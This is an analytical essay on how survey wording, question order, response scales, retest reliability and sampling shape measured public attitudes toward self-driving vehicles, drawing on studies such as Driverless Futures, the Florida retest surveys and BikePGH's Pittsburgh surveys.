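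Pollsters can reduce such errors by offering an answer for people who have used driver assistance. *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Lee and colleagues, 2025) let respondents say they had ridden in a "fully" or a "partially" autonomous vehicle. A Tesla owner who believes Autopilot needs no supervision could still choose "fully", so asking which company ran the vehicle and in which city would also help.

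### What the name changes

Kassens-Noor, Wilson and colleagues surveyed 963 Michigan residents to test whether people react differently to "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous". They found that "autonomous" drew many more uncertain responses, while "self-driving" drew more concerns. A pollster who uses "autonomous" may therefore find less worry because fewer people know what the word means.

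Some participants in a Penn State study took "driverless vehicle" to mean one with nobody in the driver's seat, but not necessarily one that could drive itself, according to HackerNoon. People who read the term this way would probably report discomfort whatever they thought of self-driving technology.

In *Naming is framing*, Liu, Fei and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of a vehicle's name from the effect of picturing a different vehicle. They ran two experiments in China with 908 people in total. In one, they compared "intelligent", "automated", "autonomous" and "driverless" vehicles, and people reacted less favorably to "driverless". In the other, everybody read the same description of a fully automated vehicle under one of five names, and people reacted more favorably to "driverless".

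This reversal probably happened because people who got no description used the name to work out what the vehicle could do. "Driverless" suggests a vehicle with no human in charge, while an "intelligent" vehicle might only help its driver, so the groups were rating different kinds of vehicle. When a description gave everyone the same vehicle to picture, only the associations of the name differed. The names affected feelings and trust, but had only an indirect effect on the intention to use the vehicle. The Chinese words may have different associations from the English ones, so the direction of the effect may not carry over to American or British polls.

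Brand names can also create confusion. *What's in a name?* asked each driver about two of five driver-assistance systems, chosen at random and identified by name. For every behavior in the study, drivers were most likely to think it was safe while the system was on if the system was called "Autopilot". Answers differed less among the other four names.

### Five questions to the same people

Polls from the same year can seem to contradict each other. In early 2016, AAA found that three in four US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Michigan Public (2016) reported that a survey that year by the consulting firm AlixPartners found nearly 75% of people were interested in a self-driving car, and 90% if a human could take control. Mark Wakefield of AlixPartners attributed his firm's result to the survey's wording, which described the cars' advantages as well as their drawbacks.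 But the two polls also had different respondents, and a person can be both interested and afraid.

The Driverless Futures surveys avoid the first of these problems because the same people answered several general questions. Tennant and colleagues surveyed 4,860 people in Britain in late 2021 and 1,890 in the US in early 2022, using online panels with quotas. The American results were:

| Question | Negative | Neutral or not sure | Positive |
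|---|---|---|---|
| What first comes to mind when you hear the term "self-driving vehicles"? (own words) | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| Do you think this technology should be developed? | 35% | 7% | 58% |
| Why or why not? (own words) | 39% | 23% | 38% |
| How would you feel about using the roads alongside self-driving vehicles? | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| How would you feel about riding in one instead of the existing ways you travel? | 53% | 19% | 28% |

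An advocate could report that most Americans want the technology, and an opponent could report that most would be uncomfortable using it. Of the respondents, 10% were positive in all five answers and 25% were negative in all five, so about two-thirds gave mixed answers.

Tennant and colleagues suggest that people think of riding in a self-driving vehicle today when asked about comfort, and of a more distant future when asked about development. Someone who wants engineers to keep working on the vehicles but wouldn't ride in one yet is being consistent.

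Putting the average answers on a common scale from 0 to 100 lets readers compare the effect of the question with the effect of the country. The 80 experts in the last column are a convenience sample.

| Question | US | Britain | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the technology be developed? | 58 | 54 | 86 |
| Comfort using the roads alongside | 43 | 38 | 70 |
| Comfort riding | 38 | 34 | 71 |

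Changing the question moves the average by about 20 points in both countries, while changing the country moves it by only four or five.

The 20 points could also have causes other than wording. Respondents read a definition of self-driving vehicles after writing what first came to mind, and this may have made later answers more positive. The definition covered cars, taxis, trucks, buses and delivery pods, as well as vehicles that need a human driver some of the time, so respondents could still picture very different things. Asking the questions in random order would show how much the order matters.

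### When respondents read a question differently

Tennant and colleagues also asked, "How safe do you think self-driving vehicles should be?" Among Americans, 62% chose one of the two strictest options, "much safer than the safest human driver" and "never causing a serious collision". Another 19% chose "as safe as the average human driver" or "it doesn't matter". In this second group, 72% were uncomfortable with riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 53% of the whole sample, and one person had described the technology as "Dumb, laziness, careless." Their answers may not mean that they would tolerate more risk for the sake of progress.

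Tennant and colleagues think these respondents don't want the vehicles at all and refused to engage with the question. The keenest supporters were more likely than others to set a high standard (72% compared with 58%), so an analyst who took a low standard as a sign of support would get the relationship backwards.

Sometimes an item leaves out information that respondents need to interpret it. Zoellick and colleagues asked people who had just left a self-driving shuttle in Berlin whether "using AVs requires increased attention", as part of a scale for perceived safety. The item doesn't specify whose attention, and passengers in a shuttle have nothing to attend to. Answers to it were only weakly related to answers on the rest of the scale, and the scale's reliability rose from 0.64 to 0.69 when the team dropped the item.

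People also give different answers about the same kind of vehicle depending on where they imagine themselves. In the 2026 J.D. Power survey, comfort with self-driving commercial vehicles transporting goods scored 46 out of 100, the highest of the seven ratings in the index, but only 16% of respondents were comfortable sharing the road with self-driving semi-trucks. Some respondents may have pictured a parcel arriving at their door, and others a large truck in the next lane. Analysts can also misread questions, for example by taking support for the data-reporting law in the Pittsburgh surveys as willingness to share one's own data.

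### The middle option and the habit of agreeing

A tick in the middle of a scale can mean that someone is neutral, has mixed feelings, has no view or wants to finish quickly. Removing the middle option forces people to take a side, but they don't split evenly. In the Driverless Futures survey, the question about developing the technology offered "definitely" and "maybe" for both yes and no, plus "not sure", but no middle option. When asked to explain their answers, 16% of the whole sample had said yes but gave neutral reasons, such as asking whether the vehicles would be safe enough, while only 4% had said no and did the same.

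If all of these people had chosen a middle option, support would have fallen from 58% to 42%, opposition from 35% to 31%, and the lead for development from 23 points to 11. The 58% includes a lot of weak support, but the original figures aren't wrong, since many of these people may lean towards yes.

People also seem readier to say what should happen than what will happen, since many have values that apply to a new technology but no basis for predicting its effects. In the same survey, more respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree" for predictions, such as whether pedestrians would take advantage of cautious vehicles, than for statements about what the rules should be.

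Some people tend to agree with any statement, a habit that researchers call acquiescence. It raises agreement with a positive statement and with its opposite:

answer to a positive statement = opinion + habit of agreeing

answer to its opposite = −opinion + habit of agreeing

Some respondents tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Subtracting their answer to a negative statement from their answer to the opposite positive one, then halving the result, leaves only their opinion. A questionnaire with equal numbers of positive and negative statements therefore cancels out this tendency, while one with only positive statements makes self-driving vehicles look more popular than they are.

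The Driverless Futures results allow a rough test of how strong the habit of agreeing with survey statements is. In one group of Americans, 42% agreed and 31% disagreed that self-driving vehicles would be dangerous for pedestrians, while 34% agreed and 37% disagreed that they would be safer for pedestrians than human drivers. Across the two statements, an average of 38% agreed and 34% disagreed. These averages would be equal if the statements were exact opposites and nobody agreed out of habit. The four-point gap is small, and the statements aren't quite opposites, because a vehicle can be dangerous and still safer than a human driver.

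Another pair of answers suggests that the habit of agreeing with everything was weak. Overall, 65% agreed that the federal government should regulate the vehicles, compared with 55% of those who agreed that technology companies should regulate them. If many people agreed with everything, the second share should have been higher than the first.

Differences in how people use the scale are harder to remove. Asking everyone to rate an ordinary taxi ride as well would help. A person who avoids the extremes will probably do so in both ratings, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the habit's effect. This works less well for people whose ratings are at the end of the scale, because they have no room to show a difference.

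### Two versions of one questionnaire

Small changes in a questionnaire can alter what researchers conclude about why people would use self-driving vehicles. In early 2020, Baburajan, De Abreu E Silva and Pereira randomly gave 2,000 Americans one of two versions of a questionnaire (*Do Open-ended Questions Influence the Measurement of Attitudes?*, 2024). Both versions asked respondents how much they agreed with the same 20 statements and included the same choice experiment about commuting, but in one version, people first answered open-ended questions.

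Fewer people gave neutral answers after the open-ended questions, as the team had also found in Denmark and India. Answers to 12 of the 20 statements differed significantly at the 10% level, while chance alone would produce about two such differences. The shifts were typically modest: if 50% of respondents would otherwise have answered above a given point on the scale, about 56% did so after the open-ended questions for the statement that the vehicles would decrease their accident risk, and about 43% for the worry that the vehicles would collect too much personal information.

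Greater enthusiasm doesn't explain all the results, because worry that a malfunction may cause accidents rose about as much as belief in a lower accident risk. A habit of agreeing doesn't explain them either, since agreement with all three statements about privacy worries fell. Baburajan and colleagues suggest that writing an answer made people stop and think, but they found no difference in the time people took and say they can't identify the cause. Some people may also have quit when they had to write, leaving a keener group. The open-ended version had slightly more graduates, though the analysis of the statements adjusted for education, age and income.

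After the open-ended questions, the odds of choosing a private self-driving vehicle over a regular car were also 43% higher, and the odds of choosing a shared one were 47% higher. If people would otherwise have chosen the three options equally often, the regular car's share would fall from a third to about 26%.

Baburajan and colleagues then built a model of intended use, in which attitudes and costs predict the choice of vehicle. Several of its conclusions depended on the version:

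| Link in the model | Without open-ended questions | With open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness → choosing a private self-driving vehicle | 0.222 | 0.330 |
| General attitude → choosing a private self-driving vehicle | 0.196 | 0.131 |
| Ease of use → general attitude | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.064 |
| Parking cost → choosing a private self-driving vehicle | −0.042 | −0.008 (not significant) |

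A city that used the version without open-ended questions would conclude that higher parking charges discourage people from choosing private self-driving vehicles, but with the other version it would conclude that the charges hardly matter. The figures for attitudes are harder to compare, because the model's units for each attitude can differ between versions.

The model fitted the answers slightly better with the open-ended questions (0.16 compared with 0.14 on a common measure of fit), which Baburajan and colleagues count as an improvement. But a better fit means only that each person's answers are easier to predict from their other answers, which would also happen if people tried to stay consistent with what they had just written. To find out which version is more accurate, researchers would need to know how the respondents later traveled.

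### Opinions about something few people had met

Critics argue that early surveys had limited validity because respondents had hardly encountered the vehicles. Zoellick and colleagues quote one such warning. The concern is that people asked about an unfamiliar object answer about whatever they imagine, which varies from person to person and, for many, will change once the real vehicle arrives. Their answers are then poor evidence of how they will react to it. In their European survey, Tennant and colleagues similarly started from the idea that people make sense of a new technology by relating it to what they already know, such as their own driving.

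This argument is stronger against forecasts than against measures of current opinion. People can sincerely oppose something they have never seen, and that opposition matters to a politician who wants to know whether voters would accept a trial next month. Some researchers use different words for the two. *Acceptability and Acceptance of Connected Automated Vehicles* uses "acceptability" for an evaluation or intention, and "acceptance" for an attitude or for behavior such as buying a vehicle. It classes most of the research it reviews as about acceptability, because few people had experience with the vehicles and those who did had mostly gained it in experiments.

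A small field test seems to offer the critics only weak support. In *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) observed twelve people doing other tasks in an autonomous car and found that their attitudes didn't affect where they looked or how often they intervened in the driving. They concluded that studies without field tests might be unreliable. With twelve people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Glances and interventions are also different from deciding whether to ride.

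The argument is weaker in cities with robotaxis, where residents can watch the vehicles in traffic. InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* reports that in J.D. Power's 2024 robotaxi study, 76% of people who had ridden in one were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 34% of non-riders in the same cities and 20% of the general population without that experience. J.D. Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) presents the results as a sign that people like robotaxis once they ride in one, but much of the gap may exist because confident people choose to ride. Higher confidence also doesn't prove that riders' answers are more valid.

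Riders are still a minority in these cities. If 5% of residents have ridden, as in Los Angeles County in 2026, and J.D. Power's percentages apply, overall confidence would be 0.05 × 76% + 0.95 × 34%, or about 36%. That is close to the 34% among non-riders, so a citywide poll mostly measures the views of people who have never ridden in a self-driving vehicle. In early 2022, just over half of the Maricopa County respondents hadn't seen the local self-driving services or didn't know about them.

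Even a ride gives people an opinion of only one vehicle. The Berlin shuttle riders rated how safe they had felt on the ride at 4.4 out of 5 on average, but the general statement "I feel safe when using AVs" averaged 3.6. Their shuttle had gone no faster than 12 km/h with an operator on board, so they had good reason to be less sure about other vehicles. One rider wanted an "I don't know" option. The critics' argument therefore no longer applies to questions about Waymo in Phoenix, at least for residents who have seen or used it, but it still applies to questions about a private car that can drive itself anywhere.

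### Testing and explaining the questions

In a think-aloud pretest, a few people say what they are thinking as they answer a draft questionnaire. If someone says, "I'm imagining my brother's Tesla", the researcher knows that the item needs a better description. The number of people matters:

chance that at least one participant misreads an item = 1 − (1 − share who misread it)ⁿ

where n is the number of participants. With ten people, the chance is 65% for a misreading that affects one in ten respondents, and 40% for one that affects one in twenty. To have a 95% chance of meeting the more common problem, a researcher needs 29 people, and even then the participant has to say something that reveals it.

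Kaufman and colleagues tried their survey on about ten people and revised questions that seemed ambiguous or confusing. They decided against formally testing how people understood the items, because most came from questionnaires that other researchers had validated. Skipping that test was a reasonable way to save time, but an item that works for one vehicle or population may fail for another. For example, the Berlin team used an established acceptance scale meant to measure usefulness and satisfaction separately, but its riders' answers showed only one factor.

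Kaufman and colleagues also gave their 1,457 respondents, mostly students, a short definition and a cartoon of a self-driving sedan in traffic. The cartoon made respondents less likely to picture a truck or a shuttle. But the definition described vehicles that bring a passenger from one place to another "safely", so respondents read that the vehicles were safe before rating whether they were dangerous. This may have raised trust.

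The evidence that descriptions change answers is stronger than the evidence that they make answers more accurate. The reversal Liu and colleagues found shows that a description can even change which name people prefer. A pollster could easily test whether adding a picture helps by showing it to a random half of respondents, then asking everyone whether a person in this vehicle has to watch the road. The picture works if more people in that half answer correctly. Pollsters could test a think-aloud pretest the same way, by giving half the sample the original wording and the rest the revised wording.

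Attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, remove careless respondents but not careful ones who misunderstand the subject. Kaufman and colleagues kept only people who passed three of these checks, but a careful respondent who thinks Autopilot is self-driving would pass all three. A comprehension check would catch that person, but removing everyone who fails can leave an unusual sample, as it may have done in Cai and Xiong's 2023 experiment. Pollsters can instead keep everyone and report results separately for those who passed and those who failed. If the two groups are equally comfortable, the confusion probably had little effect on the overall figure.

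## Answers that change when people are asked again

A person who understands a question may still answer it differently a month later. Suppose the share of a city's residents who rate robotaxis as safe rises from 32% to 40% between two surveys. Some people may have changed their minds after a ride or a news story. Others may have the same opinion but now picture a Waymo instead of a Tesla on Autopilot. Random error also changes individual answers, but most of these changes cancel out in a large sample. The second survey may also have reached different people. If 60% of technology enthusiasts and 20% of everyone else think robotaxis are safe, the total is 32% when enthusiasts make up 30% of the sample and 40% when they make up half of it.

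Researchers can look for these causes with three designs. In a repeated cross-section, they ask different people the same questions at each date. In a panel, they question the same people again, often months later. The third design, a two-week retest, is a short panel. Few people will really change their minds in two weeks, but most will have forgotten exactly what they answered.

| Cause of a changed answer | Repeated cross-section | Panel | Two-week retest |
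|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Invisible, because nobody answers twice | Measurable with three or more rounds | Measurable, if nobody has really changed |
| Real change of mind | Only the net change shows | Net change shows after two rounds | Too short to show much |
| Changed understanding | Looks like a change of mind | Looks like a change of mind | Unlikely in two weeks |
| Changed sample | Looks like a change of mind, unless weighting corrects it | Happens only if people drop out | Happens only if people drop out |

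A panel needs a third round because, after two, a person who has changed their mind looks the same as one who ticked the wrong box. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how three rounds can separate the two:

reliability = (correlation of rounds 1 and 2 × correlation of rounds 2 and 3) ÷ correlation of rounds 1 and 3

Random error weakens the correlations between all three rounds equally, while real changes in attitude accumulate and weaken the correlation between rounds 1 and 3 most. If rounds 1 and 2 correlate at 0.60, rounds 2 and 3 at 0.60, and rounds 1 and 3 at 0.50, the reliability is 0.72, and people's true attitudes in the first two rounds correlate at 0.60 ÷ 0.72, or 0.83. The method assumes that the item is equally reliable in every round.

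None of the three designs can detect whether people's understanding has changed unless researchers also ask them what they picture. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reduces the problem by keeping its definitions of the automation levels the same every year, even though they may no longer match the latest engineering standard. But a respondent who has since seen a Waymo may still picture something new when reading the old definition.

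### Two questionnaires from Florida

Researchers at the University of Florida retested two questionnaires after two weeks. One was the Automated Vehicle User Perception Survey, covered in *Construct Validity and Test–Retest Reliability of the Automated Vehicle User Perception Survey* (Mason, Classen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers analyzed answers from 312 US adults, of whom 202 were MTurk workers and 110 were drivers aged 65 or over from another study. Participants marked their agreement with 28 statements on a line scored from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept 20 of the statements. They invited 137 of the MTurk workers to answer again, and 84 did. These workers' total scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their earlier scores, and the correlations for single items ranged from 0.56 to 0.89.

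The other questionnaire concerns shared self-driving rides and uses the same kind of scale. Mason and Classen (2023), in *Develop and Validate a Survey to Assess Adult's Perspectives on Autonomous Ridesharing*, gave it to 553 MTurk workers and retested 100 of them, leaving out one extreme case. Answers to individual items correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 between the two rounds.

Both studies also report an intraclass correlation (ICC), and these figures look much better. An ordinary correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, so it would still be 1 if everyone's second score were exactly ten points higher. The form of ICC that both studies name, ICC(2,1), counts such a shift as disagreement. With two rounds and a large sample, it is

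ICC(2,1) = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance in round 1 + variance in round 2 + squared difference between the averages)

where the covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the average and the spread stay the same, the ICC equals the correlation, and if either changes, the ICC is lower. It should therefore never be much higher than the correlation, but in the ride-sharing survey it is higher on every scale.

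A different form of ICC describes the reliability of each person's two scores averaged together. It is higher, at most 2r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the correlation, but it doesn't explain the published figures either:

| Ride-sharing survey | Correlation | Highest ICC for two scores averaged | Published ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to use, trust and safety | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Potential benefits | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
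| Accessibility | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Total score | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The size of the changes confirms that there is a problem with the ICC of 0.99. Mason and Classen report that about 95% of changes in the total score should lie between −16.89 and 16.19 points, which implies a standard deviation of 8.4 for the changes. For an ICC of 0.99, the scores themselves would need a standard deviation of about 60, but on a scale from 0 to 100 it can't exceed 50. The correlation of 0.86 implies a standard deviation of 16, which is believable, so the correlations are the figures to use.

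The earlier questionnaire's retest reliability is harder to judge because its total score has an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.95 but a rank correlation of 0.76. The ICC may be right, since it would require total scores to have a standard deviation of about 21 points, and the published item figures imply about 20 for the full sample. The rank correlation could be lower if most people had similar scores, so that small changes altered their ranks. Without the individual scores, 0.76 is the more cautious estimate.

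Even the correlations may be higher than they would be for the general public. People who come back for a second survey are probably more careful than those who don't, and some may remember their first answers.

### How many people change sides by chance

Suppose researchers divide people at the middle of a safety scale, so that half count as "safe" and half as "unsafe". If nobody changes their mind and the scores follow a normal distribution,

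share who change sides = arccos(r) ÷ 180°

where r is the retest correlation and arccos gives the angle whose cosine is r. With a correlation of 0.70, the best of the single items in the ride-sharing survey, the angle is 45.6 degrees and the share is 25%. Out of 1,000 people, 127 move from "unsafe" to "safe" in two weeks, and another 127 move from "safe" to "unsafe". A company that counted only the first group could announce that a quarter of the 500 skeptics had come round, although nobody had changed their mind.

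With a correlation of 0.85, 88 people would move in each direction, but an ICC of 0.99, taken at face value, implies only about 23. A researcher who trusted the 0.99 and saw 88 people move to "safe" after a publicity campaign would wrongly credit the campaign with most of them.

The smaller group also appears to change its answers more often. If only 300 of the 1,000 people say "safe" at first, and the correlation is again 0.70, about 109 people switch from "safe" to "unsafe" and the same number switch the other way. That is more than a third of those who first said "safe" but only 16% of those who first said "unsafe". A journalist might conclude that supporters of self-driving vehicles change their minds more easily than opponents, even though both groups answer equally reliably.

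Opinion polls usually offer four or five options rather than a line from 0 to 100, so the exact shares will differ. But random error moves about as many people one way as the other, so the difference between the numbers moving each way is better evidence of a real change than either number alone.

### Do people have an opinion to report?

So far, random error has meant noise around a real opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many people who answer surveys have no opinion to report. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When they were asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors. Converse concluded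 that a minority had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random.

The same pattern could also come from unreliable measurement of stable attitudes. By Heise's formula, if all three correlations are 0.30, the reliability is 0.30 and the true attitudes correlate perfectly. In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen argued similarly that most people have stable opinions and that vague questions measure them badly.

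John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third explanation in 1992. They argued that most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Suppose someone has six reasons to avoid robotaxis and four to ride in them, and three of the ten come to mind at random each time they are asked. The person says "comfortable" if at least two of the three favor riding, which happens a third of the time. The chance of giving different answers in two surveys is then 2 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 44%. Someone with nine reasons against and one in favor would never change their answer.

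A person who answers by tossing a coin, as in Converse's theory, would change their answer 50% of the time, so a single retest can hardly distinguish them from the ambivalent person Zaller and Feldman describe. The retest correlations in Florida don't settle the matter either. If 65% of people had perfectly firm opinions and 35% tossed a coin, the correlation would be about 0.65, which is in the range for single items. But the theories make different predictions about what happens when people are reminded of a consideration. The reminder should shift an ambivalent person's answer in a predictable direction, but it shouldn't do so for someone who answers at random, because they have no considerations for it to add to.

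Several results about self-driving vehicles fit Zaller and Feldman's account better. Two-thirds of Americans in the Driverless Futures survey gave mixed answers across five general questions, as people with conflicting considerations would. In the experiment by Baburajan and colleagues, people who had first written about the vehicles gave fewer neutral answers and agreed more with both a benefit and a worry about malfunctions. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), information about risk changed participants' trust before they experienced automated driving but had no significant direct effect afterwards, while errors by the vehicle lowered their trust. Participants may have recalled the recent driving instead of what they had read, though they may also have sensibly given more weight to what they saw.

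Converse's argument fits questions that call for knowledge or a view on policy details. Some of the Americans who answered YouGov's question about traffic deaths and injuries may have guessed, and few people have considered whether local authorities should receive a vehicle's data. But almost everyone has been a passenger or been frightened in traffic, and can draw on that experience when a pollster asks about comfort or safety.

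The reason answers change affects how to use the results. If respondents answer at random, their answers pull the total towards the middle and don't show what they want. If they average the considerations that come to mind, the total reflects a real balance of reasons, but a crash or an advertising campaign can change it by changing those considerations.

### Before and after a ride

A ride gives people new things to consider and may also change how they understand the question. In *Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2020) took 71 people on a trip of about 7 km through Seoul or Daejeon. Before the trip, 39% said they would use a robotaxi as soon as it became available, and 61% said they would wait until it was safe enough. Afterwards, 96% said they would use one immediately. The other three people had all been in more than one traffic accident,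 and each expected robotaxis to be safe only after 2050.

Random error can't explain a net change of 57 percentage points, because it would have moved people in both directions. But a human drove the supposed robotaxi from behind a partition, while participants were told that she would take control only in an emergency. She drove smoothly and avoided sudden stops, although the team staged a few surprises, such as obstacles on the road. Participants may have sincerely changed their minds, but a careful human driver had won them over. In the team's own check, 74% thought the car had driven entirely by itself and the rest thought the safety driver had sometimes intervened, although the team writes in one passage that everyone believed the vehicle was fully autonomous.

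Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers, since they had spent about three hours with the team for pay and gave their answers about future use in interviews. All of them had volunteered, and 73% were in their teens or twenties. A comparison group could have taken the same trip in the same car, knowing that a human was driving, and answered the same questions before and after. If that group also became keener on robotaxis, the ride's technology could not explain their change.

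A trial in Dunedin, Florida, is better evidence because the rides differed in quality. Long, Shi and colleagues surveyed 161 people before and after they rode a self-driving shuttle there between May and July 2022 (*Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, 2023). The shuttle had no steering wheel, carried an attendant and went no faster than 20 km/h on a 1.6 km loop. People rated on a five-point scale how comfortable they would be as a passenger, as a pedestrian near the shuttle and as a driver sharing the road with it. A researcher on board counted the abrupt stops.

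More abrupt stops made people more likely to lower their ratings. In the team's model, a passenger with an income below $100,000 and a short commute had about a 5% chance of becoming less comfortable after a ride without an abrupt stop, and about a 29% chance after a ride with one. During the trial, another vehicle hit the shuttle from behind just after the shuttle braked sharply. Nobody was hurt, but all four participants on board lowered their ratings as passengers and as drivers.

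Passengers on rough and smooth rides had the same reason to please the researchers, so politeness can't easily explain these results. Overtaking cars, branches and lost communications caused many of the stops, so passengers didn't choose how rough their ride was. Comparing the two kinds of ride therefore shows an effect of the shuttle's behavior, even if politeness raised everyone's second rating.

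Long and colleagues conclude that the stops had the greatest effect on people's ratings as drivers, but the coefficients in their model imply a larger effect on their ratings as passengers. For a man with a short commute and no strong interest in technology, one stop raises the chance of a lower rating as a driver from about 22% to 34%, an increase of 12 percentage points. The increase for his rating as a passenger is 24 points.

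Some people in the trial also filled in the "before" form during the first few minutes of the ride, which would hide any effect of those minutes. Long and colleagues describe the earlier questions as about safety and the later ones as about comfort, although both used the same scale from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable". If the wording differed, that may have changed some ratings. The team also found that people with high incomes or long commutes gave lower ratings as passengers at first and were more likely to raise them later. The ride may have made them more comfortable, but people who start low on a five-point scale also have more room to go up.

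Other experiments found little change, which suggests that people don't automatically give more favorable answers the second time. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), 28 participants rated their general tendency to trust automation at 3.24 on average before the study's drives and 3.37 afterwards, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation that chance could easily explain. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) compared trust before and after people repeatedly received mistaken explanations from a self-driving vehicle. The only significant change was a drop in how well people felt they understood the vehicle's decisions.

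Regular passengers may change their views more than people who ride once. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), robotaxi users said their trust had grown as they took more rides without the problems they had expected. Experience seems to have changed their minds, but they were recalling their earlier attitudes, and people whose trust had fallen would probably have stopped riding and been harder to recruit.

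### Following the same people for longer

For *Public Opinion on Route 12*, researchers at ETH Zurich questioned 1,408 randomly selected residents near a self-driving bus line in Neuhausen am Rheinfall in early 2018, in the first of three planned surveys. Such a series can show how many individuals change their minds only if it is a panel, meaning that the same residents answer each time.

*Automated Vehicles* (Kroesen, Milakis and van Wee, 2023) reports one of the few published panels that show which respondents changed their answers. The respondents were experts from a European research network, surveyed in December 2018, December 2019 and May 2021. The number of complete responses fell from 61 to 26 to 15. Only 19 people answered both of the first two rounds, and only eight answered all three, too few to use Heise's method.

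The 19 experts rated 38 possible effects of self-driving vehicles, such as less congestion or more car travel. Kroesen and colleagues found that the experts had become less optimistic overall, but only three of the 38 averages changed significantly at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about four. Two experts moved from the optimistic group to the critical one and one moved the other way, so 16% switched in a year. Random error would move slightly more than that in two weeks on a scale with a retest correlation of 0.85. The data are therefore consistent with no real change.

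In the first round, these experts' average confidence in their answers was below "moderately confident" in all 12 areas, including traffic safety. A year later, their confidence had risen by a statistically significant amount in three areas. People can evidently become surer of an opinion without changing it, and a survey that records only the opinion would not detect this.

Newer panels track public opinion over time, but they were designed mainly to explain acceptance, not to count how many people change their minds. *Temporal patterns of user acceptance and recommendation of the automated buses* (2025) surveyed passengers of self-driving buses in Stockholm more than once. It found that comfort and convenience mattered most for passengers' satisfaction and for how useful they thought the buses were. Everyone in the analysis had ridden one, so the results can't show how opinion develops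 among people who never do.

A panel study in Singapore surveyed 650 people twice. According to Academic Jobs' *Panel Study Illuminates Pathways from Social Trust to AI Acceptance*, attention to news about self-driving vehicles predicted greater trust in developers and regulators, which in turn predicted acceptance. Surveying the same people twice can show that attention came before trust, but people who already liked the technology may have both read more about it and grown more trusting.

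Jansen, Colley and Rädler (2025) had participants watch real driving videos from a passenger's viewpoint over three days, with a morning and an evening commute each day. Repeated trips can show whether a first reaction fades, although a viewer at home is in no danger from the vehicle's mistakes.

The best recent evidence of real change among ordinary drivers is still a small panel by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in which 54 people stopped preferring a self-driving vehicle and 27 started to. If random error moved 27 people each way, it accounts for two-thirds of the 81 switches. Some of the remaining 27 people who stopped preferring a self-driving vehicle may have changed their minds, and others may have started picturing a different vehicle.

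## The Pittsburgh surveys of cyclists and pedestrians

Pittsburgh was one of the first cities where people walked and cycled among self-driving vehicles. Uber began testing them there in September 2016, with employees on board. BikePGH, a nonprofit that campaigns for people who cycle and walk, surveyed residents about the vehicles in 2017 and 2019. Bedekar's warning about prejudice, current events and misread questions is about the answers to these surveys.

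### Who answered, and what they rated

For the first survey, BikePGH emailed its 2,900 donor-members, and 321 of them (11%) replied. The group then opened the survey to everyone, promoted it on its website, on social media and in news articles, and received another 798 responses, according to BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017). BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) describes similar recruitment for the second survey, but without a separate round for members. Both surveys used convenience samples, which probably overrepresent keen cyclists and people who follow news about the technology.

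| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,119 | 795 |
| BikePGH members | 29% (members' round only) | nearly 50% |
| Had met a self-driving vehicle while cycling | 35% | 53% |
| Had met one while walking | 46% | 61% |
| Followed news about them to a large or moderate extent | 59% | 73% |
| Felt safe near them | just under 60% | 61.4% |

Respondents rated how safe they felt on a typical day near self-driving vehicles, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). They also rated how safe they felt near human-driven cars, which provides a useful baseline. In both years they felt safer near self-driving vehicles.

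Self-driving cars drove differently from human-driven ones, so their higher rating doesn't show whether respondents were prejudiced for or against them. In 2017 many people wrote that the self-driving cars kept to the speed limit and used their turn signals. Others disliked being unable to make eye contact with a driver.

The ratings also describe test cars with an employee behind the wheel, so they may not apply to robotaxis with no one behind the wheel. BikePGH acknowledged that people outside couldn't tell whether the computer or the employee was driving, so some of the reported encounters must have been with a human driver.

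Eric Boerer, who ran the surveys, thought Pittsburghers were more positive than other Americans because they encountered the vehicles on their streets, according to TribLive's *Pittsburgh residents don't fear driverless vehicles, survey says*. That is plausible, but AAA's national polls asked about riding in a self-driving vehicle, not being near one, and used random samples, unlike the Pittsburgh surveys. Either difference could produce a large gap even if exposure had no effect.

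BikePGH's own 2017 survey gave only weak evidence that exposure to self-driving vehicles affected people's opinions. About 10% of members disapproved of using the city as a testing ground, whether or not they had cycled near one of the vehicles. Among the public, 16% of those who had cycled near one disapproved, compared with 20% of those who hadn't. If the 798 public respondents were split about evenly between those two groups, the margin of error for the four-point difference would be about five points, even in a random sample.

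### Did people feel safer in 2019?

The rise in the share who felt safe, from just under 60% to 61.4%, is too small to count as a change. For two random samples of these sizes, the margin of error for the difference would be 4.4 points. A change in who answered could also explain the whole rise. Members made up 29% of the first sample, or somewhat more if some of them answered in the public round, and nearly 50% of the second. If members were eight points more likely than other people to feel safe, their larger share would raise the total by 1.7 points (0.21 × 8). A gap of that size is plausible, since members were six to ten points less likely than the public to disapprove of the testing in 2017.

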